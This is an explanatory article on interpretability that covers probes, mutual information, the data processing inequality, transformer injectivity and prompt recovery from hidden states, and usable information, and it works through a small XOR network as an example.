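# Reading distant properties from the intermediate layers of neural networks

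## What makes a property distant, and how information moves through a network

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps arranged in layers. Each layer takes the numbers the previous layer produced, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes new numbers on. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are called its activations, or its representation of that input. Engineers choose how the network learns, but they don't choose what the activations in the middle layers come to represent.

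*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the study of what networks represent back to Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work on concepts spread over many units. It also describes a burst of studies between 2016 and 2019 that catalogued what researchers could extract from a layer, such as word classes and sentence length. Properties far from the raw input are harder to extract, such as an abstract concept, a fact several inferences away, or a word not yet written. Whether anyone can recover these from the intermediate layers depends partly on how a network moves information and partly on what counts as recovering them.

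### One sentence through a transformer

Transformers are the architecture behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. If a transformer that predicts the next word of a text is given "The keys to the cabinet", the verb that follows should be "are", because the subject is the plural "keys". The nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular and would take "is".

The network first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words (here, five whole words). For each token's position, it keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned code for that token. This running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself; every layer reads from it and adds a result back. The vector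 may have a few hundred numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. At the start, the vector at the fifth position encodes little more than the word "cabinet", and nothing about keys.

A transformer layer then performs two steps. The first, attention, moves information between positions. A layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head computes a query, a key and a value at every position, all shorter vectors. To update the fifth position, the head compares the query there with the key at each position up to the fifth, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head uses these weights to mix the values, multiplies the mixture by more learned weights, and adds the result to the fifth vector. Suppose training has made the query at "cabinet" match the key vector at "keys" strongly enough to give it a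 weight of 0.9. Then most of what the head adds to the fifth position comes from the second, and this can include the information that the noun there is plural.

After attention comes a small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position alone. It cannot fetch anything from "keys", but it can transform what attention has already brought, for instance by turning "plural subject" into a push towards "are". If h stands for the vectors that enter the layer, the layer computes

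h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Both steps add their output to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have contributed. Elhage and colleagues point out that a contribution persists unless a later layer removes it. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the fifth vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary. If the network has predicted correctly, "are" scores higher than "is".

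This account is simplified, and a large model may well handle agreement by several routes at once, but a very small model does behave much as the account describes. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained transformers with two layers and one head on template sentences that put up to three distracting nouns between subject and verb. The models' verb form was correct more than 99% of the time. When they blocked the single attention link from the verb back to the subject in the second layer, accuracy fell to chance in three of four training runs. Accuracy did not collapse in the fourth run, which fits their finding in a related task that training can produce more than one solution.

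### How much of the input a layer can draw on

Attention lets a layer draw on any earlier word at once, which other architectures do not allow. A convolutional network, the older standard design for images, computes each first-layer unit from a small patch of the image, say 3 by 3 pixels, using the same weights for every patch. Each second-layer unit combines a 3 by 3 block of first-layer units, so it depends on 5 by 5 pixels, and each third-layer unit depends on 7 by 7. The part of the image that can affect a unit is called its receptive field. A first-layer unit cannot detect that an ear and a tail belong to the same animal, because its receptive field is too small to include both.

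Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, dropped this restriction. Their vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a text transformer treats a token. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, gives 196 positions, and attention can link any two of them from the first layer on. In the lowest layers, some heads spread their attention over most of the image, while others attended mainly to patches near their own.

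Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, compared vision transformers with ResNets, a widely used family of convolutional networks. They measured how far each transformer head attends, averaged over 5,000 images. The lowest layers had both short-range and long-range heads, while the highest had only long-range heads. Receptive fields in the ResNets grew gradually with depth; in the transformers they were larger from the start and became much more global about halfway through. The lower half of a ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a transformer's.

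Early layers that have access to the whole image still seem to need local information. Raghu and colleagues found that larger transformers trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, without the 300 million images used elsewhere in the study, did not learn to attend locally in their early layers and performed much worse. They take this as a sign that using local information early matters for good performance, though a shortage of data could have caused both the lack of local attention and the poor results.

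A layer's number is therefore a poor measure of how far its contents are from the input. A transformer's first attention layer can reach the most distant word in a text, but it gets only that word's embedding. Anything the network must first compute about that word is available only to later layers.

### Four kinds of distance

A local feature is a property of a small part of the input, such as the identity of one word or an edge in one patch of an image. A distant property is separated from the activations being examined in any of four ways.

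The fact that a photograph shows a dog is distant from the pixels because it is more abstract. In *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment*, Du, Dai and colleagues (2026) summarise earlier work on trained vision networks as a progression from colours, edges and textures in the shallow layers to parts and whole objects in the deep ones. Many different arrangements of edges can depict a dog, and no single edge is enough to identify one.

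Distance by place separates "keys" from its verb. The plural is a local feature at the second position and is distant only when someone examines the activations at the fifth.

A property is distant by steps of inference when the network has to work out one fact to reach another. For example, the correct next word after "The currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands is the" is "euro". France links the tower to the currency, but the text never mentions it. Researchers call such an unstated intermediate answer a bridge entity.

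A property is distant in time when it concerns output the model has not yet written. For example, after a model writes the first line of a rhyming couplet, one can examine its activations at the start of the second line for signs of the word that will end that line, several words later.

Real properties are often distant in more than one way. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the Jacobian lens, a technique that converts an activation into a ranked list of words that the activation tends, on average over many contexts, to make the model produce later. When applied to intermediate layers of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens produced words for a bug in code the model was processing and for the biological function of a protein given only as a raw sequence. A protein's function is abstract, and it also depends on parts of the sequence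 that are far from one another. These examples were selected, so they show that such readouts occur but not how often.

### What a probe is

Probes are more common than the Jacobian lens, but unlike the lens, they need labelled examples. A probe is a separate, usually very small model that predicts a chosen property from a network's activations.

Suppose the property is whether the subject of a sentence is plural. A researcher collects a few thousand sentences with known answers and runs each one through the network, whose own weights stay frozen. For each sentence the researcher saves the activations at one layer and one position, say the last word before the verb. A linear probe then computes

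ŷ = g(W·h + b)

where h is the saved vector, W and b are the probe's own weights, and g converts the weighted sum into a prediction, for instance a probability that the subject is plural. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the errors on one part of the sentences. The test uses the rest. If half of the test subjects are plural, guessing gives 50% accuracy, and a probe that reaches 95% has found something in h that goes with grammatical number. Repeating this for every layer yields a curve of where in the network the property becomes easy to predict. A nonlinear probe puts one or more hidden layers between h and the prediction and can pick up more complicated patterns.

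Testing probes only on the kinds of sentence covered by their training data can miss important differences between them. Sharma and colleagues also tested theirs on kinds that the training data had not covered. The probe for the subject's number was at least 0.99 accurate on both. A probe for the number of distracting nouns failed on the unfamiliar kinds, with an R² of −12.3, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

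A good probe score also doesn't show how prominent a property is in the layer. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reverses the test by reconstructing the activations from known properties of the input and measuring how much each property contributes. In a speech model tuned to identify speakers, a probe could still predict phonetic categories from the top layers with non-trivial accuracy, although phonetic features accounted for a negligible fraction of the variation in those layers.

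### Present, readable, used, carried

"The layer contains the property" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

A property is present if the activations carry statistical information about it, regardless of the decoder needed to extract it. It is readable if a decoder of a stated, limited kind, such as a linear probe, can predict it from the activations. It is used if changing it in the activations changes the network's output in the way expected from that change. It is carried from one stage to a later one if the later stage has it because the earlier stage passed it on, so that changing it at the earlier stage also changes it at the later one.

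Information can be present in a network's input without being easy to read. The pixels of a photograph contain all the information the network will ever get about the dog in it, because processing can only preserve or lose that information. Yet a weighted sum of pixel values detects dogs poorly, because a dog's position, orientation and colour vary between photographs, and no fixed set of weights works for all of them.

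Sharma and colleagues tested whether models use a property that a probe can read from them. They trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, in which each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. A linear probe on the second layer could predict the nesting depth, the number of brackets open at that point, with a correlation of 0.67 in the harder versions of the task. Erasing the directions that the probe relied on did not reduce the models' accuracy. Blocking attention to the matching bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, nearly to zero, while blocking a randomly chosen link lowered it by 0.014. However, further interventions inside the attention mechanism indicated that depth and distance do help to determine where attention goes. The erasure therefore shows only that the models can do without depth at the place where the researchers removed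 it.

*Representation Without Control* (2026) found a similar gap in Gemma, a family of language models from Google. A linear readout detected whether an earlier gain or loss had been realised or existed only on paper, even on prompts unlike those used to build the readout. But pushing the activations along the same direction did not reliably change the risks the model then chose. The same problem arises in studies of the brain. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from large parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object.

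A network can use a property without carrying it forward to later layers. Consider a hypothetical network that classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Its first layer represents the grammatical number of the subject and of the verb, and its second layer represents only whether the two match. Changing the subject from singular to plural in the first layer changes the network's output, so the network uses the subject's number. But if singular and plural are equally common among both subjects and verbs, and the two vary independently, then whether they match gives no information about the subject's number, which therefore can't be read from the second layer.

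Information added to a transformer's residual stream persists unless something removes it. For example, *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, shows that the models write certain features into small subspaces of the stream, which later layers then read. One such subspace in GPT-2 has only three dimensions and indexes the items of a list by position. When it has to hold many items, the model has trouble copying the right one.

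Finding the same property in an early layer and a late layer does not prove that the late layer got it from the early one. Hu and colleagues note that when researchers disable attention heads, later components partly compensate, to a degree that varies by input. The late layer may therefore have rebuilt the property from other sources.

### A network small enough to write out

Nobody fully knows which of these four claims hold for a given property in a large model. The wiring of the following network can be described in two lines, so we can tell exactly which ones hold.

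The input is four independent bits, x1, x2, x3 and x4, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, so all 16 possible inputs are equally likely. The network uses only one operation, exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 if its two bits differ and 0 if they are equal.

| Stage | What it stores |
|---|---|
| Input | x1, x2, x3, x4 |
| Layer 1 | a = x1 XOR x2, b = x3 XOR x4 |
| Layer 2 | p = a XOR b |

There is no residual stream, so each layer stores only what its row lists. The output p is the parity of the four-bit input, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, layer 1 stores a = 1 and b = 0, and layer 2 stores p = 1, which is correct because three of the bits are ones.

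XOR is within reach of ordinary network arithmetic. Two simple units that replace negative sums with zero are enough, since

x1 XOR x2 = max(0, x1 + x2) − 2·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

The formula gives 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 2 − 2 = 0 when both are 1. Applying it to a and b instead of x1 and x2 gives p.

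## Whether the information is present at all

Only the last layer of the XOR network stores the input's parity as a single number, but all three stages contain the parity equally in the loosest sense of "contains".

### Counting in bits

Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of information measures uncertainty as entropy. For a property Y that takes the value y with probability P(y), the entropy in bits is

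H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only 0.47 bits, because guessing heads is usually right. The mutual information between Y and a set of activations Z is the drop in uncertainty about Y that comes from seeing Z:

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

Here H(Y | Z) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once Z is known. Suppose half the subjects in a set of sentences are plural and, for each sentence, the best possible guess from the activations has a 10% chance of being wrong. The uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

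In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) describe mutual information as an upper limit on what anyone can extract, which only someone who knows the true probabilities can reach. This limit allows for any decoder and any amount of background knowledge, so a property is present in a layer exactly when its mutual information with the layer is above zero.

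In the XOR network the parity is odd for eight of the 16 inputs, so its entropy is 1 bit. Anyone who has all four input bits can work out the parity with certainty, and so can anyone who has both a and b from layer 1. No uncertainty remains in either case, and the mutual information is the full 1 bit at every stage. Other properties fare worse:

| Property | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
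| Parity p | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| a (whether x1 and x2 differ) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| x1 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Information about the first input bit is lost at layer 1 because *a* depends only on whether x1 and x2 differ, and x2 is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The numbers stay the same or fall along each row.

### Why an earlier layer cannot hold less

They can't rise, for a simple reason. Suppose someone has a decoder that reads a property from layer 20 of a network. Give them the activations of layer 5 instead, and they can run layers 6 to 20 themselves and then apply the same decoder. Whatever layer 20 offers, layer 5 offered already:

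I(Y; later layer) ≤ I(Y; earlier layer)

This is the data processing inequality. It needs three premises:

1. Both sides count the whole layer, with the activations at every position.
2. The later layer depends on the input only through the earlier one, with no connection that goes around it.
3. Nothing that happens between the two layers brings in news about Y from outside, so any randomness there is unrelated to Y.

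Studies of transformers often examine only part of a layer, and most probes read the vector at a single position. That position can gain information even when the layer as a whole does not. In "The keys to the cabinet", the vector at "cabinet" starts with no information about whether the subject is singular or plural, provided that the two nouns vary independently in number. After attention, it may have close to a full bit, but that information was already in the layer, at "keys". When a probe's accuracy rises with depth, this may be because information has arrived from elsewhere in the text, because information already there has become easier to read, or both.

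Connections that bypass a layer can also make a later layer appear to gain information. If a wire is added to the XOR network that carries x1 straight to layer 2, layer 2 will have one bit about x1 while layer 1 still has none. The inequality holds again if the wire is counted as part of layer 1. In a transformer, the residual stream at all positions is a complete stage because the next layer reads nothing else, but the output of a single attention head or MLP is not, because the residual stream also carries information around it.

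The chain also covers only one pass through the network. When a language model writes text, each word becomes input to the next pass, so a result computed in the last layers at one position can reach the first layer at the next.

Estimates can appear to violate the inequality even when its premises hold. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, mention a 2023 analysis of VGG16, a convolutional network without bypass connections, in which the inequality held for all but one layer. Because the inequality is a theorem, the exception is most likely an estimation error.

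A prompt may not contain enough information to determine a fact about the world. One that asks about tomorrow's weather in Paris carries very little information about that weather, and no layer can carry more than the prompt does. A prompt that names France, however, determines its capital. The network's weights may store the link between the country and its capital, but the weights are the same for every input, so they are part of the processing and don't add to the information in the prompt.

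A layer can even have mutual information with facts the network never learned. For example, someone could identify a village from the embedding of its name, then look up its population in a gazetteer. Without an outside source, a decoder can recover a fact only to the extent that the input and what the network has learned determine it.

### Information over long chains

If each stage can only lose information, a very long chain of stages might lose nearly all of it. The Telephone Theorem, a result by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, describes what information remains. It is named after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line.

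Let M₀ be the original message and M₁, M₂ and so on the later versions, each of which depends only on the one before. The mutual information between M₀ and Mₙ never rises and never drops below zero, so it has to settle at some level. Up to this point the theorem is close to a truism. Its more useful part concerns what happens after the level has settled, when each step must conserve the remaining information perfectly. Perfect conservation requires a deterministic constraint, meaning that some function of one message always equals some function of the next:

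fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁)

All the surviving information about M₀ passes through the value that these functions share. The XOR network has such a constraint. The parity of the four input bits equals a XOR b, which equals p, so the value stays the same even though its form changes at each stage.

A long chain can lose almost all the information even when each step is nearly perfect. If players pass on a single bit and each has a 1% chance of reversing it, the mutual information with the original is 0.92 bits after one step, 0.56 after ten and 0.013 after a hundred. The exception is a chain that makes more and more copies. If each piece of string is used to measure two new ones, every cut adds an error, but the average length changes less and less from one generation to the next. In the limit, the average carries information that no individual piece carries reliably.

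Applying this theorem to neural networks takes some caution, because it concerns infinite chains and networks have perhaps a hundred layers. Most networks also run without noise, so a layer loses information only when it gives the same activations to inputs that had different activations in the previous layer.

A more basic objection is that information lost at one stage can come back. Someone who forgets an idea can find it again in a book. In a transformer, attention can retrieve a word's identity from its original position long after the vectors at other positions have lost it. The theorem still applies if each stage is defined to include the book, or all positions in the text, but then it doesn't imply much about any particular place where a researcher might look.

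### Whether a transformer loses anything

The data processing inequality doesn't determine how much information a real network loses. Some common operations merge different inputs. For example, max(0, x) turns both −1 and −5 into 0. But *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that standard decoder-only transformers, which predict each token from the ones before it, are almost certainly injective, meaning that different prompts always give different final vectors at the last position. That vector alone therefore identifies the entire prompt.

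The proof starts with two different prompts, s and s′. Let r(s; θ) be the final vector at the last position when the network's weights are θ, and let

D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

be the squared distance between the two vectors. The prompts collide when D(θ) = 0. All the parts of the network, including the softmax and smooth activation functions such as GELU, are real-analytic, which roughly means that a power series describes them exactly around every point. D is therefore real-analytic too. A function of this type is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume, much as a polynomial in one variable is either zero everywhere or has a few isolated roots.

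One setting of the weights that gives two prompts different representations is enough to rule out that the difference between them is zero everywhere. If the prompts differ in the last token, the network can pass that token's embedding through. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy the first differing token to the last position. The weights that give both prompts the same representation therefore have zero volume, and random initial weights from a continuous distribution avoid them with probability one. Since there are finitely many prompts up to a given length, this holds for all pairs at once.

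Nikolaou and colleagues show that the probability of a collision stays at zero after any finite number of gradient descent steps. Each step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten a region that has volume into one that has none, so training has zero probability of moving the weights into the forbidden set.

The theorem assumes step sizes between 0 and 1 and a real-analytic activation function, which excludes max(0, x) because of its kink. It also doesn't cover quantization, which rounds numbers to a small set of values, or tying, which gives two tokens exactly the same embedding. A network with tied tokens can't distinguish prompts that differ only in which of the two they use.

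A further limit is that the proof concerns real numbers, which have unlimited precision, while computers store only a fixed number of digits. In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the vector at one position has 4,096 numbers, so at 16 bits each it can take at most 2^65,536 values. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts exceeds this at lengths above roughly 3,900 tokens. The model accepts far longer prompts, so some must share a vector. Nearly all possible prompts of that length are gibberish, though, so two ordinary texts might still never share one.

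Nikolaou and colleagues searched for collisions, which they defined as two prompts whose last-position vectors are less than 0.000001 apart, and found none. They took 100,000 prompts from web text, Wikipedia, code and other sources and compared every pair, about 5 billion in total. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Phi-4-mini, TinyStories-33M and members of the GPT-2 and Gemma 3 families. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. For GPT-2 Small and the smallest Gemma 3, they also took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and they again found no collisions.

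Rounding the weights to 8 or even 4 bits produced no collisions either. In the three models tested at different precisions, the smallest distance was larger after rounding than before. Quantization removes the guarantee but doesn't seem to cause collisions in practice.

### Recovering the prompt

An injective network has an inverse, at least in principle. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm, SIPIT, that computes it. SIPIT needs the network's weights and the activations of one layer at every position of the prompt. It works from left to right:

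1. Start with an empty prompt and the observed vector at the first position.
2. Pick a candidate token, append it to the tokens recovered so far, and run the network up to the chosen layer.
3. Compare the new vector at this position with the observed one. If they match within a small tolerance, keep the token. If not, try another.
4. Move on to the next position and repeat until the last.

The method works because the vector at a position depends only on the tokens up to that position. Once the earlier tokens are known, only the token at that position has to be found, so recovering the whole prompt takes at most as many trials as the length of the prompt times the size of the vocabulary. Using gradients to choose which candidates to try first usually makes the search much shorter.

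On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took more than an hour. With Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both rounded to 4 bits, SIPIT recovered all 50 ten-token prompts after trying less than 0.22% of the vocabulary per token on average.

These results don't test the most striking part of the theorem, that the vector at the last position is sufficient on its own. They use the vectors at all positions, so each vector has to reveal only one new token. Nikolaou and colleagues leave to future work an efficient method that uses only the last vector.

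Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a slower variant that gives some idea of where recovery is difficult. They also worked position by position on the last layer of GPT-2 Small, but they adjusted an artificial embedding by gradient descent until the network reproduced the observed vector, then looked for a real token nearby. With up to 1,000 steps per token and 2,000 candidates, they recovered 66.9% of 450 ten-token prompts exactly. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, they recovered 97.5% of 200 prompts.

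Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the improvement to the wider choice of candidates, but the extra steps also helped, because 2,000 steps with the original 2,000 candidates gave about 84%. On a shared set of 100 prompts, their best setting reached 96% at 30.6 seconds per token, while SIPIT reached 100% at 0.65 seconds per token.

Most errors were in common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. The embeddings of these tokens lie close together, so a slight inaccuracy leads to the wrong one. Names, technical terms and numbers were much easier to recover. An attacker could also tell when recovery had failed without seeing the original text, because feeding a wrong token back through the network gives a clear mismatch. The experiments cover one small model and short English prompts.

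At least in the earlier part of some image networks, the details of the input are stored with a good deal of redundancy and do not depend on the last decimal places of the activations. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, added noise to activations and then searched for an input that would produce something close to the noisy version. They measured differences as one minus the correlation. In the lower and middle layers of the image network VGG19, they could shift the activations by 0.7 on this scale and still recover an image within 0.1 of the original. The same was true of the lower and middle layers of one vision transformer, DINOv2, but only of the lower layers of another, CLIP.

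### The dispute over compression

An older theory holds almost the opposite, that deep networks learn by discarding what they don't need. In 2015 Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed to analyse networks with the information bottleneck, a method that looks for a representation T of the input X that keeps what is relevant to a target Y and drops the rest. Formally, it minimises

I(X; T) − β I(Y; T)

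where β sets how much relevant information is worth. The idea became famous through *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), by Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby. As *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) recounts, they followed a small network during training and saw two phases. At first the layers' information about both input and target increased. Then, in a longer phase, their information about the input fell. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this compression explains why deep networks do well on new data.

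I(X; T) was hard to measure. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) points out that in a network without noise whose inputs vary continuously, it is infinite for standard activation functions. For a finite set of inputs that a layer keeps distinct, it equals the entropy of the inputs and doesn't change during training. To get a value that changed during training, researchers sorted activations into bins and treated all values in a bin as equal.

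The original network used the tanh function, which pushes large positive values towards 1 and large negative values towards −1. As training makes the weights larger, more activations end up close to 1 or −1. Values such as 0.991 and 0.998 then fall in the same bin, so the measured information drops even though the values are still distinguishable.

Andrew Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018 with the activation function ReLU, max(0, x), and the compression disappeared. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) concludes that the compression phase comes from activation functions that flatten at both ends and is not inherent in learning. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues found in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that the bins had measured how activations for inputs of the same class gradually cluster together.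 Training does cause this geometric clustering, but the clustering doesn't require any loss of information.

*Information Bottleneck* calculated the mutual information exactly instead of estimating it, by using networks whose activations take only a limited set of values. Compression appeared only in the last hidden layer of the tanh networks and in none of the hidden layers of the ReLU networks.

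*Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists several later studies that did find compression with ReLU, including one in which it appeared only when training penalised large weights. The link between compression and performance on new data is also uncertain. According to *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026), networks can do well without clear compression and can compress while doing badly.

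*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) revives the theory for language models. It reports that the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo2 first gains information about its input during training and then slowly loses some, approaching the theoretical optimum for predicting text. Across six families of models, those closer to the optimum also did better on benchmarks.

Their measure is also coarse. It softly assigns each activation vector to a set of random directions, and most of the results treat only a single token as the input, because longer contexts are too numerous to count. A model could keep every prompt distinct and still score as highly compressed. The finding is therefore compatible with injectivity, and it probably reflects how activations group together more than what has become unrecoverable.

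The injectivity theorem doesn't cover convolutional networks with ReLU, so they are a better place to look for real losses of information. Spiridonov and colleagues measured how well a linear decoder can reconstruct the small patch of input that each layer reads. In seven of nine networks, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one pixel, the decoder recovered nearly all of the variance at the first layer but only 10% to 40% of it at the last. How strongly a layer compresses its input predicted the share recovered more consistently than depth did.

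But the patches overlap, so information missing from one output may still be present in neighbouring ones. Larger decoders also recovered more, and Spiridonov and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound. They show that reconstruction becomes harder with depth in most of these networks, but they do not establish how much information is lost.

### Why presence is too weak a test

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) concluded from the data processing inequality that BERT's vectors carry exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself, whatever BERT has or hasn't learned about grammar. BERT is a language model from Google that gives each word a vector which depends on the whole sentence. Years before the injectivity proof, they assumed that no two sentences share the same vectors. Each sentence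 determines its vectors, so the vectors can't carry more information about grammar than the sentence does. Under the assumption, the vectors also determine the sentence, so they can't carry less.

Their experiments also show how far real measurements fall short of this ideal. A probe gives only a lower bound on mutual information, since a better probe might extract more. For English, a word's part of speech had an entropy of 3.61 bits. Their best probe on BERT's vectors left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.39 for fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. For Basque, the probe left more uncertainty with BERT (0.36 bits) than with fastText (0.29 bits). Under the same assumption, BERT's vectors identify the word and so contain all the information in fastText's, but the probe had not learned to extract it from the training data available.

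Proof that a property is absent from a layer would still be valuable, since no decoder could read it and no later layer could compute it from there. But in a whole layer of a transformer, the property is almost always present. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a table of countries and capitals is enough to find "Paris". Because the word is a function of the prompt, it counts as fully present in the input embeddings, before the network has computed anything. The same is true of the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, even if the network needs several steps to recall it, and of the product of any two numbers in a prompt.

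Testing whether the information is present can't show what the layers do, because every layer passes for every such property. Depth changes how much work remains for the decoder. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommended studying how easily information can be extracted instead of how much there is. Usable information, which limits the decoder to a stated family, is one way to measure this.

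## Whether a limited decoder can read it

Xu and colleagues introduced usable information in 2020 under the name V-information, where V is a family of decoders that the researcher chooses in advance, such as all linear probes. Each decoder f in the family takes activations z and assigns a probability f(y | z) to every possible value y of the property. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average penalty that any decoder in the family can achieve:

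H_V(Y | Z) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(y | z)

H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the decoder receives a fixed placeholder, such as a vector of zeros, instead of the activations. Usable information is the difference between the two:

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

Hewitt explains in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* that the family V must include decoders that ignore the activations, for instance by setting all their weights to zero. Access to the activations then can't make the best decoder worse, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

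Hewitt illustrates the difference with imaginary boxes that take in hard logic puzzles. One box prints the solution using two nonsense words, one for true and one for false. Another prints a serial number unique to each puzzle. Both outputs have as much mutual information with the solution as the puzzle itself does, since either one determines the solution in principle. But a few solved examples are enough to decode the nonsense words, while someone given the serial number still has to solve the puzzle.

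### Why readability can grow with depth

The data processing inequality relies on a decoder that can run the remaining layers. A linear probe can't do that, so it may extract more information from a later layer than from an earlier one.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) presents a photograph of a lion on the savannah twice, once as hexadecimal digits and once as a picture. Whether the photograph shows a lion is at most one bit of information. The digits contain at least as much information as the picture, but only the picture would let a person notice the lion in time to escape. Similarly, a network's layers can, without adding any information about the lion, turn pixels into numbers from which a weighted sum can detect it.

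Processing can also help a decoder that has no such limit, because decoders learn from finitely many examples. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* analyses a two-class problem and a classifier that approaches the best possible one as its training data grow. It proves that for any finite number of training examples, some way of processing the input beforehand makes the classifier more accurate. A real probe's score therefore depends on both the decoder family and the amount of training data, as Pimentel and colleagues' Basque result also suggests.

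### What a linear probe reads in the XOR network

In the XOR network, every stage has 1 bit of mutual information with the parity. The usable information for a linear probe is very different:

| Property | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity p | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| a (whether x1 and x2 differ) | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| x1 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The zeros for parity follow from its covariance with each input bit. Whatever the value of x1, the other three bits make the parity odd half of the time, so the covariance between x1 and p is zero, and the same holds for the other bits. Because the bits are independent, the least-squares weight on each is its covariance with p divided by its variance, so every weight is zero. The best linear readout is therefore the constant ½, which explains none of the variance in p.

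Layer 1 does no better than the input, since p is odd half the time whatever the value of a alone or b alone. At layer 2 the readout is p itself, which explains all the variance. A linear probe that outputs probabilities gives the same result. At the input and at layer 1, it can do no better than assign odd parity a probability of ½ every time.

A classifier that only has to draw a line between odd and even does somewhat better. The four possible pairs (a, b) are the corners of a square, with odd parity at (0, 1) and (1, 0) and even parity at (0, 0) and (1, 1). A line that cuts off one corner classifies three of the four cases correctly. No line gets all four. A rule that predicts odd parity when u·a + v·b + c is positive would have to satisfy

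u + c > 0 and v + c > 0, but c ≤ 0 and u + v + c ≤ 0

The first pair of conditions adds up to u + v + 2c > 0 and the second pair to u + v + 2c ≤ 0, which is a contradiction. At the input, the best rule of this kind gets 11 of the 16 cases right, for example by predicting odd parity whenever at least three bits are ones.

So at layer 1 a linear rule can be 75% accurate even though linear regression explains none of the variance. Standard training wouldn't find that rule, because squared error and log loss are both lowest for a probe that ignores a and b. Anyone claiming that a property is readable needs to specify the score as well as the decoder.

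Allowing a slightly larger family of decoders also changes the result. A decoder that can multiply pairs of numbers as well as add them can read the parity perfectly from layer 1, since p = a + b − 2ab. Pairwise products of the input bits still explain none of the variance in the parity, because the parity is independent of any three of the four bits.

### Probes that improve at every layer

Alain and Bengio used linear probes to measure how separable image classes become as a network processes a photograph. They took ResNet-50, a convolutional network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, and trained a probe to predict the same classes after each of its 16 blocks of layers. The probes' error rate was 0.99 on the input, 0.94 after the first block, 0.77 after the eighth and 0.31 after the last.

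Inception v3, another convolutional network, has layers with hundreds of thousands of features, so they gave each of 17 probes 1,000 randomly chosen features. After about two weeks of training, the probes' error again fell from the first layers to the last, a trend they describe as "almost perfectly monotonic".

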